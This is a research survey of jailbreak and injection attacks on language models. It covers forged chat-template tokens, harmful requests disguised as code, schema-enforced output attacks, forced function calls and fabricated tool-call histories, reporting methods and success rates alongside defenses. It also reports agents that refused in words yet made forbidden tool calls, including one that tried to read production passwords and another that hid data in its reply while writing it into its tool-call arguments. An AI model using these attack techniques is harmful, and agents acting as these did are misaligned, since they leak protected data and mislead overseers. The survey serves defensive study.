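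Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, to see where the preference for reserved tokens comes from. Untuned models don't reliably end their messages, so the researchers couldn't count successful attacks. Instead, they measured how strongly each model favoured the attacker's tool over the user's, using logits, the raw scores that are converted into probabilities. Before tuning, reserved markers made almost no difference to Qwen3-1.7B and reduced the preference for the attacker's tool by 0.46 logits in Qwen3-8B and 2.60 in Seed-OSS-36B. After tuning, the markers increased that preference in all three models, by 7.82 logits in Qwen3-1.7B but only 0.33 in Seed-OSS-36B.

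A simple explanation is that instruction tuning shows the model reserved markers only where a real message begins or ends, so the model learns to treat what follows a marker as a new message. This training lets the model follow a conversation, but it also gives a forged marker authority if the software lets the marker through.

The effect was smaller in complete agent tasks. On AgentDojo, the identity gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B across 409 pairs of tasks. For Llama-3.1, which Zhan and colleagues tested only on banking tasks, the success rate was 19.1% with reserved tokens and 6.7% with split markers. These attacks count as successful only if the agent completes a whole series of actions, so all the success rates were lower, which left less room for a gap.

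### The earlier study that found no effect

A few months earlier, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had concluded the opposite about Qwen3-8B in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*. According to Zhan and colleagues, when Deng and colleagues split the markers into single characters, the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Deng and colleagues concluded that the attack depended on text that looks like tags, not on reserved tokens.

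Zhan and colleagues split the markers in the same way on their own cases, but counted successful attacks instead of measuring probabilities. The success rate on Qwen3-8B fell by 54 percentage points. With the earlier study's probability measure, the same data almost reproduced that study's result, as the probability fell only from 99.998% to 99.860%. On Llama-3.1, the probability fell from about 96% to 56%.

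They call this a ceiling effect. On Qwen3-8B, the probability started above 99% in every case they examined, so it could hardly show a change. It may have stayed so high while so many attacks failed because of how they measured it. They supplied the start of a tool call themselves and compared only the names of the available tools. A model running freely may not call a tool at all, and splitting the markers may affect whether it calls one more than which one it chooses.

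The earlier study also selected cases in which the forged template succeeded and a plain injection failed. When Zhan and colleagues applied the same selection to their own data, the gap on Qwen3-8B grew, so selection doesn't explain the null result.

The way the markers are split still matters a great deal on Qwen3-8B. Splitting them in the tokeniser's normal way produced a gap of 8 points, while splitting them into single characters produced a gap of 54. The model apparently recognises a marker's text much more easily in a few familiar pieces than letter by letter. Deng and colleagues were therefore partly right about Qwen3-8B, since the marker's appearance accounts for much of its effect on that model. They had less reason to conclude that the reserved token has no effect, and the results for the other three models contradict that as a general claim.

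### Why ordinary text can fool hosted models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may not be able to solve the problem just by making sure that outside text never becomes a reserved token. Edelman and colleagues split every copied marker into ordinary tokens, and their attacks still did nearly as well as genuine requests on several hosted models. The findings of Zhan and colleagues might suggest that this defense would work, but they tested models that people run themselves.

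These findings are compatible because the reserved token is only one source of authority. Even without it, the forged template succeeded in 40% of cases on Llama-3.1 and 75% on Qwen3-8B. The attacks also differed. Zhan and colleagues used one short, fixed block for each model to isolate the effect of the tokens. Edelman and colleagues forged a longer exchange with a plausible assistant reply, a user request, and a fake tool call and result, which gave the model misleading content as well as misleading structure.

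Training may explain why hosted models accept imitated markers. A company that trains its model against ordinary injections teaches it to distrust commands in tool results. In the small model that Edelman and colleagues built, this kind of training made the model rely more on structure without teaching it to tell genuine markers from copies. Commercial models may have had similar training, but this is a hypothesis because their training data are not public. Reasoning could add to the problem, since Qwen3-8B recognised split markers mainly when it could reason about them. If the same is true of the much stronger reasoning models that companies now sell, their skill at interpreting unusual text would also make them more likely to mistake a forgery for a real message.

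Outsiders can't run the identity-gap test on these models because a public API accepts text and the company's software chooses the tokens. We therefore don't know how much more effective the attacks would be with genuine reserved tokens.

Results from open models limit how much writing style can explain. Ye and colleagues showed that user-style text often still registers as the user's when real tool markers surround it. Zhan and colleagues kept the style constant, and changing only the tokens still shifted the attack's success by 39 to 66 points on three of the four models. Both findings can be true if a marker most strongly affects the text immediately after it. In that case, the genuine marker at the start of a long tool result would do little to weaken a convincing request further down, while a forged marker just before the request would make it much stronger.

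A pasted function definition may work because it resembles a registered one. The reserved-token effect can't explain it, because the definition has no forged markers around it. Models recognise users partly by their style. If they also recognise tool definitions partly by their notation, a definition in a user's message could gain some of the authority of a developer's. These experiments forged speakers and tool results but not function definitions, so they didn't test this explanation directly.

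## How can code blocks and required output formats defeat a refusal?

A model refuses a request by writing a refusal, and some jailbreaks make that less likely by presenting the request as code to complete or a data structure to fill in. Any chat user can try this, but the model can still refuse. Other attacks use constrained decoding, in which software removes every next token that would break a schema. This can make a refusal impossible, but the attacker must be able to supply the schema through the API. People easily confuse the two kinds of attack because both may involve the same piece of JSON, which software enforces only in the second kind.

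### Requests presented as code

CodeAttack (Ren et al., 2024) puts a harmful request inside unfinished code and asks the model to complete the code. The idea is that models learn to refuse mainly in ordinary conversation, and this training may not carry over to programming. CodeChameleon (Lv et al., 2024) also uses code completion, but encrypts the request.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues compared both methods with their own attack on function calls. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used GPT-4 to judge the replies.

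| Model | CodeAttack | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 78% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 46% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 76% | 70% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted CodeAttack almost completely, but CodeChameleon succeeded against it 90% of the time, so resistance to one code-based attack doesn't imply resistance to another. Gemini's rate partly reflects Google's safety filter, which is separate from the model and blocked 34% of the requests in the CodeChameleon test.

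Even small changes to the code could affect how often an attack succeeds. *BreakFun* (Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, 2025) lists success rates of 12%, 32% and 81% on GPT-4 Turbo for three versions of CodeAttack that used different data structures.

### BreakFun

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas published an attack called BreakFun in October 2025. The attacker poses as a beginner, shows the model a short program and asks what it would print. The program contains the attacker's request and defines a data structure with harmless-looking fields. To show the output, the model has to fill in the structure, which produces the harmful answer. The message also includes detailed instructions to explain the program step by step. The program never runs and no software enforces the structure, so the attacker needs only a chat message. Like a policy-file prompt, the attack depends entirely on how the model interprets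 the text.

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas tested BreakFun on 13 models, none of them from 2026, with the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. It succeeded 89% of the time on average. The seven open models that they ran themselves, all fairly small, averaged 98%. The six that they reached through an API, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K2, averaged 78%. They attribute the difference to the companies' safety systems. That is plausible, but the two groups contained different models, some of them very different in size, so the safety systems may not explain all of it.

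Another model, Qwen3-Max, judged the replies. Three human experts reviewed 500 of its 1,300 verdicts, and their majority view matched its verdict in 98.2% of those cases. The study defines success as a reply with specific content that someone could act on. However, Qwen3-Max was instructed to check only whether the reply contained harmful information, which is a less strict test. Some of the successes may therefore be less useful to an attacker than the definition suggests.

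### Does the structure distract the model?

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas explain their results as "cognitive misdirection". They think the model concentrates so much on the technical task that it overlooks the harm in the request. To see which parts of the message mattered, they removed one part at a time and tested each version on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 12B.

| Version of the message | Average success rate |
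|---|---|
| Complete | 95% |
| Without the beginner's story | 89% |
| Without the step-by-step instructions | 78% |
| Without the data structure | 46% |

The data structure clearly contributes the most, but this doesn't show that it works by distraction. Its fields for steps and details also specify what the answer should contain. If only specific answers count as successes, removing the fields could lower the success rate by making the answers vaguer, even if the model refused no more often. The effect of the step-by-step instructions is ambiguous in the same way, because they also include a request for a complete example.

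The experiment also didn't include plain requests for comparison, so we don't know whether the remaining 46% comes from the rest of the message or from requests that these small models would have answered anyway.

A better test would ask for the same details every time and vary only the difficulty of the technical task. If distraction is the cause, a harder task should produce more harmful answers. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas acknowledge that misdirection is still a hypothesis.

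Their proposed safeguard provides somewhat better evidence. A second, smaller model reads each message before the main model. It copies out every sentence and every piece of quoted text inside the code, then judges each one separately. It flags the whole message if it judges any piece harmful. The researchers tried three models in this role and compared them with Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta.

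| Guard model | BreakFun attacks caught | Borderline tasks wrongly flagged | Plainly harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| Ministral 8B | 91% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 63% | 0% | 0% |

Without the copying procedure, the first three models caught only 50 to 70% of the attacks. This suggests that models are worse at recognising a harmful request when code surrounds it. But the procedure also makes the guard model reason before it decides and consider each piece of text separately, so the improvement may not come only from removing the code. Judging a message is also a different task from answering it, so the main model might fail for another reason.

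The false alarms matter because many of the borderline tasks are ordinary work, such as designing a data model for traffic monitoring. All the harmless tasks appeared inside BreakFun's format, so the test doesn't show how often the safeguard would flag normal code. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas designed the safeguard against this one attack and didn't test it on others. It needs to find a readable request in the message, which CodeChameleon's encryption might prevent.

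### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding forces the output to follow a required format, even if the model would otherwise have departed from it. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that repeats for every token. The software works out which tokens the schema allows next, given the text so far. The model scores its whole vocabulary as usual, and the software then picks the next token from the allowed ones.

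*AdapTrack* (2025) gives the formula. *AdapTrack* divides each allowed token's probability by the total for all allowed tokens, and every other token gets zero:

new probability of an allowed token = its original probability ÷ total original probability of all allowed tokens

new probability of any other token = 0

Suppose someone asks a model to name its favourite colour. Without a required output format, the model would decline with a probability of 0.95, perhaps by explaining that it has no favourite, but the developer's schema permits only "red" or "blue". For simplicity, the table treats each possible answer as a single token.

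| Answer | Original probability | Allowed by the schema? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to choose | 0.95 | No | 0 |
| "red" | 0.03 | Yes | 0.03 ÷ 0.04 = 0.75 |
| "blue" | 0.01 | Yes | 0.01 ÷ 0.04 = 0.25 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | No | 0 |

The model is now certain to choose a colour, although nothing inside it has changed. It is still three times as likely to pick red as blue, but its tendency to decline no longer affects the answer. A developer who sees only "red" can't tell that the model would almost always have declined.

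*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the total probability of the allowed tokens, 0.04 here, the "feasible mass". The smaller it is, the more the software changes what the model would have written. It can be small in ordinary use too. For example, a model that would naturally answer in a sentence gives very little probability to the opening brace of a JSON object.

Constrained decoding can remove other behaviour that a developer wants to keep. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that enforcing a JSON schema blocked the tokens for tool calls, so the models stopped using their tools. It proposes letting the model finish its tool calls before the software applies the schema.

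### When can a model still refuse?

The schema in the colour example lists every permitted answer, so the model can't refuse without breaking it. Many schemas also have free-text fields, where a model can write a refusal and still follow the schema.

Some companies give the model another way to refuse, outside the required format. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that the model could still refuse unsafe requests, and that the API would report a refusal in a separate value. Its current guide, *Structured Outputs*, also tells developers that a reply may not match their schema if the model refuses for safety reasons. OpenAI's service therefore doesn't apply the formula quite as strictly as the example does.

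A model may fail to use these options, though. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this with harmless questions that had no answer. In one test, models had to describe what people were saying about a social-media post with 12,400 likes. They saw the post but none of its replies, so the honest response was that there was no evidence.

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of cases when it answered in prose. When the prompt asked for JSON with required fields, it invented one in all 40 trials. No software enforced this schema, so GPT-5.5 could have refused, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in all 40 trials. When each field allowed an answer meaning "insufficient evidence", GPT-5.5 always used it. A requested format can therefore completely change a model's answer even when the model could still answer differently.

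The type of field also affected whether the model made up an answer. In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to summarise a customer's phone call without a transcript. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because that field offered only a fixed list of moods. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that none was available.

Usman then enforced the schema on five open models, which invented answers in 98 to 100% of trials. This result is weak evidence about the effect of enforcement, because the same models had already invented answers in 82 to 100% of trials in prose and in every trial with the unenforced schema. GPT-5.5's rate was low enough to show a clear increase, but Usman ran the enforced test only on open models. The questions also tested honesty, and a model that invents an opinion might still refuse a dangerous request.

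### The schema as a second input channel

In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Zhang group that tested MCP tools, used constrained decoding to jailbreak models. They first posted the study in March 2025 as *Output Constraints as Attack Surface*, and the 2026 version adds newer models, including GPT-5.

An API request contains messages and a schema. Developers normally use the schema to control the form of the reply, but it can also dictate exact words by giving a field only one permitted value. The software then makes the model write those words and continue from them. The schema is therefore a second way to put text into the model's context, and that text appears in the assistant's own reply, much as it does with prefilling, where a client writes the start of the reply.

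The simpler of the two attacks, EnumAttack, puts the harmful request in the schema and keeps the message harmless. The software forces the model to write out the request, and a later free-text field gives it space to answer. DictAttack splits the request between the message and the schema so that neither looks harmful by itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and others. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, SorryBench and StrongREJECT, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. The table shows averages across the five benchmarks for the seven models with full results. In the "checked" columns, Llama Guard 3 checked the schema before the model received it.

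| Model | Plain request | EnumAttack | EnumAttack, checked | DictAttack | DictAttack, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 99% | 8% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 98% | 8% | 86% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 90% | 8% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 94% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 99.5% | 98% |
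| DeepSeek-R1 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 95% | 93% |

Zhang and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the problem in early 2025. The result for GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, suggests that the company hadn't fixed the problem by then. The researchers can't see what either company has changed since, and they didn't test any models from 2026.

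A filter that reads only messages misses EnumAttack because the harmful request is in the schema. On Llama 3.1 8B, a defence called JBShield reduced the success rate of an ordinary prompt attack from 66% to 0%. With the same requests moved into a schema, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with or without JBShield. Developers can largely solve this by checking the schema as well. Doing so with Llama Guard 3 reduced EnumAttack's average success rate from 96% to 8%.

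DictAttack is harder to detect. Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.7% of the DictAttack schemas made from AdvBench. Zhang and colleagues calculated the "checked" figures, rather than running a separate test, by lowering every success rate by the same proportion, including those for the other four benchmarks.

Their best-known figure is a 75.8% success rate against a defence that checks the message and schema together. It applies only to GPT-4o on AdvBench, with GPT-4o also acting as the checker and catching 24.2% of the attacks. Llama Guard caught slightly more, 28.6%, when given both parts. These results show that the two checkers missed most of the attacks, but they don't show that a better checker would.

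### Does the schema make safety training irrelevant?

Zhang and colleagues argue that safety training can't stop these attacks by itself, because the software overrides the model's choices. The software does this only for the words the schema dictates, which the attacker already knows. The harmful information has to come from the free-text field, where the model could still refuse or write something harmless.

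The attack therefore depends on what the model does after the forced text. Zhang and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of a reply. If a refusal normally begins there, forcing a different beginning may be enough to prevent it.

A case study on Phi-3.5-MoE, an open model from Microsoft, fits this explanation. The model refused a plain request with almost 100% probability, and asking for JSON roughly halved that. With EnumAttack, direct refusals disappeared, but harmless continuations were still very likely. Harmful continuations became the most likely only after the researchers added a system prompt. The study covered a single example on one model, so it doesn't show how widely the explanation applies.

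There is stronger evidence for Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when harmful content starts to form. The researchers compared two versions of Llama 3 8B on 50 AdvBench requests. EnumAttack succeeded 84% of the time on the ordinary version and 32% on the version with Circuit Breakers, so training the model can help a great deal even when software controls the format. But when the researchers combined EnumAttack with an automated prompt attack, the success rate on the protected version was 78%. Constrained decoding also prevents a model from ending its reply before the schema is complete, even if the model has learned to stop when it detects harmful content.

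DictAttack needs a capable model, because the model has to reassemble the request before it can answer. It succeeded only 24% of the time on the unprotected Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o mini was also less vulnerable to it than GPT-4o, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its weaker reasoning.

We still don't know how much enforcement adds to the effect of the format. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas compared BreakFun, which has no enforcement, with EnumAttack. The two succeeded about equally often on Qwen2.5 32B (100% and 99%), while EnumAttack did better on Gemini 2.0 Flash (92% to 68%). But the attacks differ in much more than enforcement. A clear answer would require sending the same schema to the same model twice, once as text in a message and once through the API field that enforces it.

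### Who can supply an enforced schema?

An attacker who wants to exploit constrained decoding must control the schema field in the API request. An API client can set that field, along with options such as forced calls, but an ordinary chat user can't, because the developer's software writes any schema. A schema pasted into a message, as in BreakFun, is only text to the model.

Some applications could give this control to outsiders. A service that lets customers design their own forms might pass their designs to the API as schemas. Third-party tools are another possible route, because OpenAI can enforce schemas on function calls as well as on ordinary replies. If an application registered an outside tool with enforcement turned on, the tool's publisher would decide what the model may write in the arguments. Zhang and colleagues tested schemas that the attacker sent directly, so it is unknown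 how well an attack would work through either route.

The attack also isn't limited to one company's software. On Llama 3.1 8B, EnumAttack worked consistently with two programs for running models and two for enforcing schemas. Zhang and colleagues left out Anthropic's models because the company's API didn't offer constrained decoding with a JSON schema. By February 2026 it did, according to *ExtractBench* (2026), so the API now has the same setting that the attack uses on GPT and Gemini models.

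## Why do models write in function arguments what they refuse to say in a reply?

A forced call makes a model use a function, but unlike a schema with fixed text, it doesn't determine the content of the arguments. In July 2024, Wu and colleagues showed that six leading models would fill those arguments with text they normally refused to write. Some newer models resist that attack well, but in later studies some models still declined a request in words and carried it out in a function call.

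Wu and colleagues proposed three reasons: companies had given their models less safety training on function calls than on conversation, a forced call left the model no way to decline, and safety filters didn't check the arguments. Their experiments mostly support the second reason, while newer evidence supports the first more strongly.

### A function that asks for the answer as an argument

Wu and colleagues registered a function that supposedly wrote fiction and put the harmful request in its description. The function's one required argument would hold the answer. In the definition, they asked for a long answer, because models tend to keep arguments short, and told the model to begin by agreeing. They then forced the model to call the function, so the user's message could be short and harmless.

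Pelrine and colleagues had tried to jailbreak GPT-4 with three functions in 2023, and all three failed. They supplied the harmful request as an argument and looked for the answer in the model's final reply. Wu and colleagues looked for the answer in the argument the model wrote, so their function didn't have to do anything.

They used the same 50 requests and the same judge as in their tests of code-based attacks. For each request they prepared up to five versions of the function, each asking for a different type of document, and stopped at the first success.

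| Model | Success on the first try | Success within five tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 86% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 98% | 100% |

When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to print the harmful text from the function argument in its final reply, the attack succeeded for 96% of requests within five tries. They also built the function into a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user can configure and share, and the attack succeeded on all 50 requests. So in 2024 the attack could also have reached people who only used the chat window, if someone else had set up the function for them.

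All these rates come from one handwritten function. A different one might have done better or worse.

### What the ablations isolate

To find out why the attack worked, Wu and colleagues tested two variations. In one, they kept the function registered but let the model decide whether to call it. In the other, they pasted the function definition into the user's message.

| Set-up | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
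|---|---|---|---|
| Registered definition, forced call | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Registered definition, model free to decline | 2% | 34% | 32% |
| Pasted definition | 12% | 0% | 4% |

The first two rows differ only in whether the model was forced to make the call, which accounts for a gap of 96 percentage points on GPT-4o, 64 on Claude and 54 on Gemini. A model that wasn't forced could decline the call or make it with harmless arguments. Wu and colleagues don't report how often each happened.

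They took the low rates for the pasted definition as confirmation that function calls had received less safety training. This comparison is harder to interpret because pasting changes three things at once. The definition moves into the user's message, the model can now refuse, and the answer appears in a reply instead of a function argument.

Comparing the second and third rows is a fairer test of the training explanation, since the model could refuse in both. The registered definition's success rate was higher than the pasted one's by 34 points on Claude and 28 points on Gemini. On GPT-4o it was lower, but the difference was only five requests out of 50 and could be chance. Something about registered functions therefore made two of the three models less safe, even without a forced call. Forcing the call had a larger effect on all three.

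A pasted definition got GPT-4o to reveal its system prompt in HiddenLayer's bank assistant, yet pasted definitions got it to comply with only six of the harmful requests. Both results make sense if a pasted definition has only a weak effect on a model. GPT-4o had good reason to refuse the harmful requests, but no instruction to keep the bank's prompt secret.

If this is right, a pasted definition should extract fewer prompts that come with a firm confidentiality rule.

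### The same attack on newer models

In 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack with its published settings on the two sets of requests they had used to retest "Do Anything Now" prompts. The table gives the results.

| Model | SafeBench-Tiny (50 requests) | JailbreakBench (100 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Max | 88% | 96% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 84% | 86% |
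| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 5% |

Both studies tested GPT-4o and found similar rates, 98% in 2024 and 90 to 98% in 2026, despite using different requests and a different judge. The much lower rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore probably reflect real differences between the models or the companies' safeguards. Anthropic's improvement is especially large, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed on 98% of requests.

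The attack also took only about 2.5 tries per request on average, less than a tenth of what the "Do Anything Now" prompts needed.

### Fabricated call history

Despite its low rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still be jailbroken through function calls. A new attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded on 91% of the JailbreakBench requests with Claude and 98.33% on average across the six models.

The new attack presents the harmful request as one step in a routine job carried out through function calls. If the model refuses or gives a weak answer, the attacker sends another request with a history in which the model appears to have been cooperating, which is possible because the client submits the history. Liu and colleagues allowed up to nine tries per request, in three conversations of up to three turns each, but the attack needed fewer than 1.5 tries on average.

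The attacker in this study is an API client, not a chat user, and the attack doesn't apply where the developer keeps the function definitions fixed on a server. The attack produces harmful text, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could also make an agent take harmful actions with real tools.

The researchers measured success with the same AI judge and threshold as in their retest of the older prompts, here expressed as 60 out of 100. Many answers were less harmful than the maximum. The average JailbreakBench score was 77, and the success rate fell sharply when the researchers required 100. The judge doesn't seem to have been far too lenient at the lower threshold, since three people who scored Claude's replies to SafeBench-Tiny counted 97% as successes, compared with the judge's 98%.

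The most useful part of the study is a comparison that keeps the cover story and examples the same but adds or removes function calls and fabricated history. The table gives success rates on SafeBench-Tiny.

| What the attack used | Average of six models | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls and fabricated history | 99.67% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Function calls only | 92% | 82% | 100% | 88% |
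| Fabricated history only | 70% | 76% | 50% | 0% |
| Neither | 42% | 34% | 22% | 0% |

Claude refused every request in ordinary conversation, with or without the fabricated history, but answered 88% of the same requests when the attack used function calls. Across models, function calls raised the average success rate by 50 percentage points without the fabricated history and by about 30 with it. The history helped most in ordinary conversation, where it raised the average by 28 points. It added less to attacks that used function calls because their success rate was already high.

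This is stronger evidence than the 2024 comparison between registered and pasted definitions, because the new attack left the models free to decline. They sometimes did, and the attacker had to try again.

Invented assistant messages can also work without function calls, though apparently less often. Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested them on models from several providers. Where the API accepted the messages, they succeeded in 0.5 to 15.7% of attempts.

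Liu and colleagues examined the template that Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, uses to assemble its input. The template puts tool definitions in the system message, where the highest-ranking instructions go, so a request in a function description has more authority than the same request from a user. The request also appears next to rules about the correct format for calls, and Liu and colleagues suggest that these rules compete with the model's safety training. The 2024 attack succeeded on 94 to 99% of requests with this model, which fits their suggestion. But they didn't test whether moving the definitions to a lower-ranking message would reduce the success rate, and other companies' templates may work differently.

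### Models that refuse and call the tool anyway

In the studies discussed so far, an attacker wrote the function. Other researchers have given models ordinary tools and asked the models to misuse them. Models that refused in words often made the call anyway.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models as agents in six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. The agents had mock tools that returned fake personal data, which the t/ool descriptions labeled as sensitive. Two of the seven harmful scenarios in each field were plain requests, and the others used known jailbreak techniques. Ordinary code checked whether a model had attempted a forbidden call, so these results don't depend on an AI judge.

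The researchers ran each scenario with three system prompts: one neutral, one that stressed safety, and one that encouraged tool use. They counted a case as a gap if the model attempted a forbidden call but its final reply contained a refusal and none of the private data. Even with the safety prompt, all six models produced such cases, 219 in total, or about 5% of the harmful runs.

With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times but made a forbidden tool call in 211 of those cases (79.3%). The share was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four models.

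The gap was especially clear in some runs of GPT-5.2, which replaced sensitive details in its reply with placeholders such as "[REDACTED]" but wrote the real values in its function-call arguments. Cartagena and Teixeira found this pattern in an exploratory review and don't say how common it was.

Some of these cases may be less troubling than they sound, because a model that looks up a record and then refuses to disclose it isn't necessarily contradicting itself. The researchers judged only the reply that came after all the function calls, so a model could have fetched the record before it recognised the problem. The prompt that produced the 79.3% figure told models to call the relevant tools before responding, which makes that order of events more likely. A hospital might still consider the lookup a privacy breach.

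Claude's figures were low mostly because it used tools less. With the neutral prompt, it made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21 to 33% for the other models, but it used no tools in 74% of runs. When Cartagena and Teixeira looked only at runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11 to 24% of them.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) removed the uncertainty about the order of events. The study gave seven small open models a harmful request, the address of a relevant web page, and a tool for fetching the page, which they could choose whether to call. Of the harmful requests that led to a call, 33.6% also received a written refusal in the same turn, before the model had seen the page. The share ranged from 0% for Mistral-7B, which rarely called the tool, to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

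These models clearly weren't waiting for the result before deciding to refuse. Fetching a web page is fairly harmless, though, and some people would want a model to read a page before judging a request. The call mattered because, averaged across the models, 74.5% of harmful requests that led to one ended in a harmful answer.

Avoiding the call didn't guarantee safety either. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers from its own knowledge in 64.5% of the remaining cases. It would have ranked as the safest of the seven models if the test had counted only function calls.

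Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat and tool use more directly. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three, covering finance, healthcare, education and law. Each group had a plain chat request, a version for a model with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure. As in Cartagena and Teixeira's study, code checked the tool calls, using 20 rules about actions such as requesting protected data or bypassing an approval.

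The last two columns cover only the harmful requests that the model refused in chat, and show how many led to an unsafe call once the model had tools.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call, ordinary wording | Unsafe call, added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
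| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls more than twice as often. A model's chat refusals are therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave with tools. Command R 7B had a low rate of unsafe calls, again partly because it used tools less. It made a call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

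Adding pressure made little difference on most models, so the gap between function arguments and replies doesn't depend on a clever jailbreak. It may depend partly on wording, because the tool versions asked for specific tools by name and the chat versions didn't mention tools.

### Do filters read the arguments?

Missing filters explain the least about this behaviour. In 2024, Gemini's safety filter stopped about a third of the CodeChameleon requests but none of those in the function attack. Wu and colleagues concluded that companies may have overlooked function calls when they set up their filters.

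A filter that doesn't check function arguments lets harmful text through, but the model still has to write that text. When Gemini could decline to call the function, the attack's success rate fell from 86% to 32%, with no reported change to the filter. Wu and colleagues treat filtering as a secondary reason because filtering doesn't affect how safe the model itself is.

### Can a model decline a forced call?

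Forcing the function call had the largest effect in the 2024 tests, and Wu and colleagues concluded that it prevented the model from refusing. But it only prevented a refusal in an ordinary reply. The argument was free text, so the model could have written a refusal there.

Models could refuse inside a function argument when told to. Wu and colleagues added an instruction to check whether the function was harmful and, if so, return an apology as the argument. When this instruction was in the function's description, the attack's success rate fell to 0% on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. (How well such instructions work as a defence is a separate question.) Without the instruction, the models apparently didn't treat the argument as a place for a refusal.

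A required field may discourage refusals even when nothing enforces it, as Usman's tests of GPT-5.5 suggested. Adding an option to report insufficient evidence solved the problem in those tests, and a function could offer a similar option. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) proposes a more general approach in which the model refuses by calling a tool that has a field for its reasons. Training then treats refusal as one of the available actions. This could help an honest developer whose agent must always call a tool, but an attacker who controls the list of tools can leave the refusal tool out.

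Forcing the model to make a function call can't be the whole explanation, because the new attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded without it, and the models in the two studies of ordinary open-model tool use didn't have to make a call either. The large effect in 2024 may itself have come from training. If a model has learned to refuse mainly by opening its reply with an apology, a forced call prevents it from refusing in the way it learned.

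### Does safety training reach function calls?

The most plausible main cause is that training focuses on written replies, although none of these researchers could see what the large companies had trained their models on. Cartagena and Teixeira propose that models produce replies and function calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the process for replies. They call this the "dual pathway hypothesis" and acknowledge that their behavioural tests can't confirm it.

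Some of their own evidence points to another cause. In one run, Claude correctly identified a jailbreak in its reasoning and resolved not to take part. It then decided to use the tools anyway, reasoning that their access controls would stop anything improper, and tried to read four production passwords and keys. Claude had apparently connected its safety reasoning to the call but reached a bad conclusion. A keyword search suggested that Claude acknowledged the risk in its reasoning in 222 of 254 unsafe runs, but nobody checked the search's accuracy.

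Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They recorded each model's internal state just before it started its reply, in the form of a long list of numbers, and compared the averages for harmful and harmless chat requests:

refusal direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests, scaled to length 1

refusal signal = how far a new state extends along that direction

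The signal was weaker when the model had tools in four of the five models, all but Llama-3.1-70B. A weaker signal also helped predict unsafe calls in all five. When comparing a prompt that led to an unsafe call with one that didn't, the signal was weaker for the prompt that led to the unsafe call in 76 to 86% of pairs, depending on the model.

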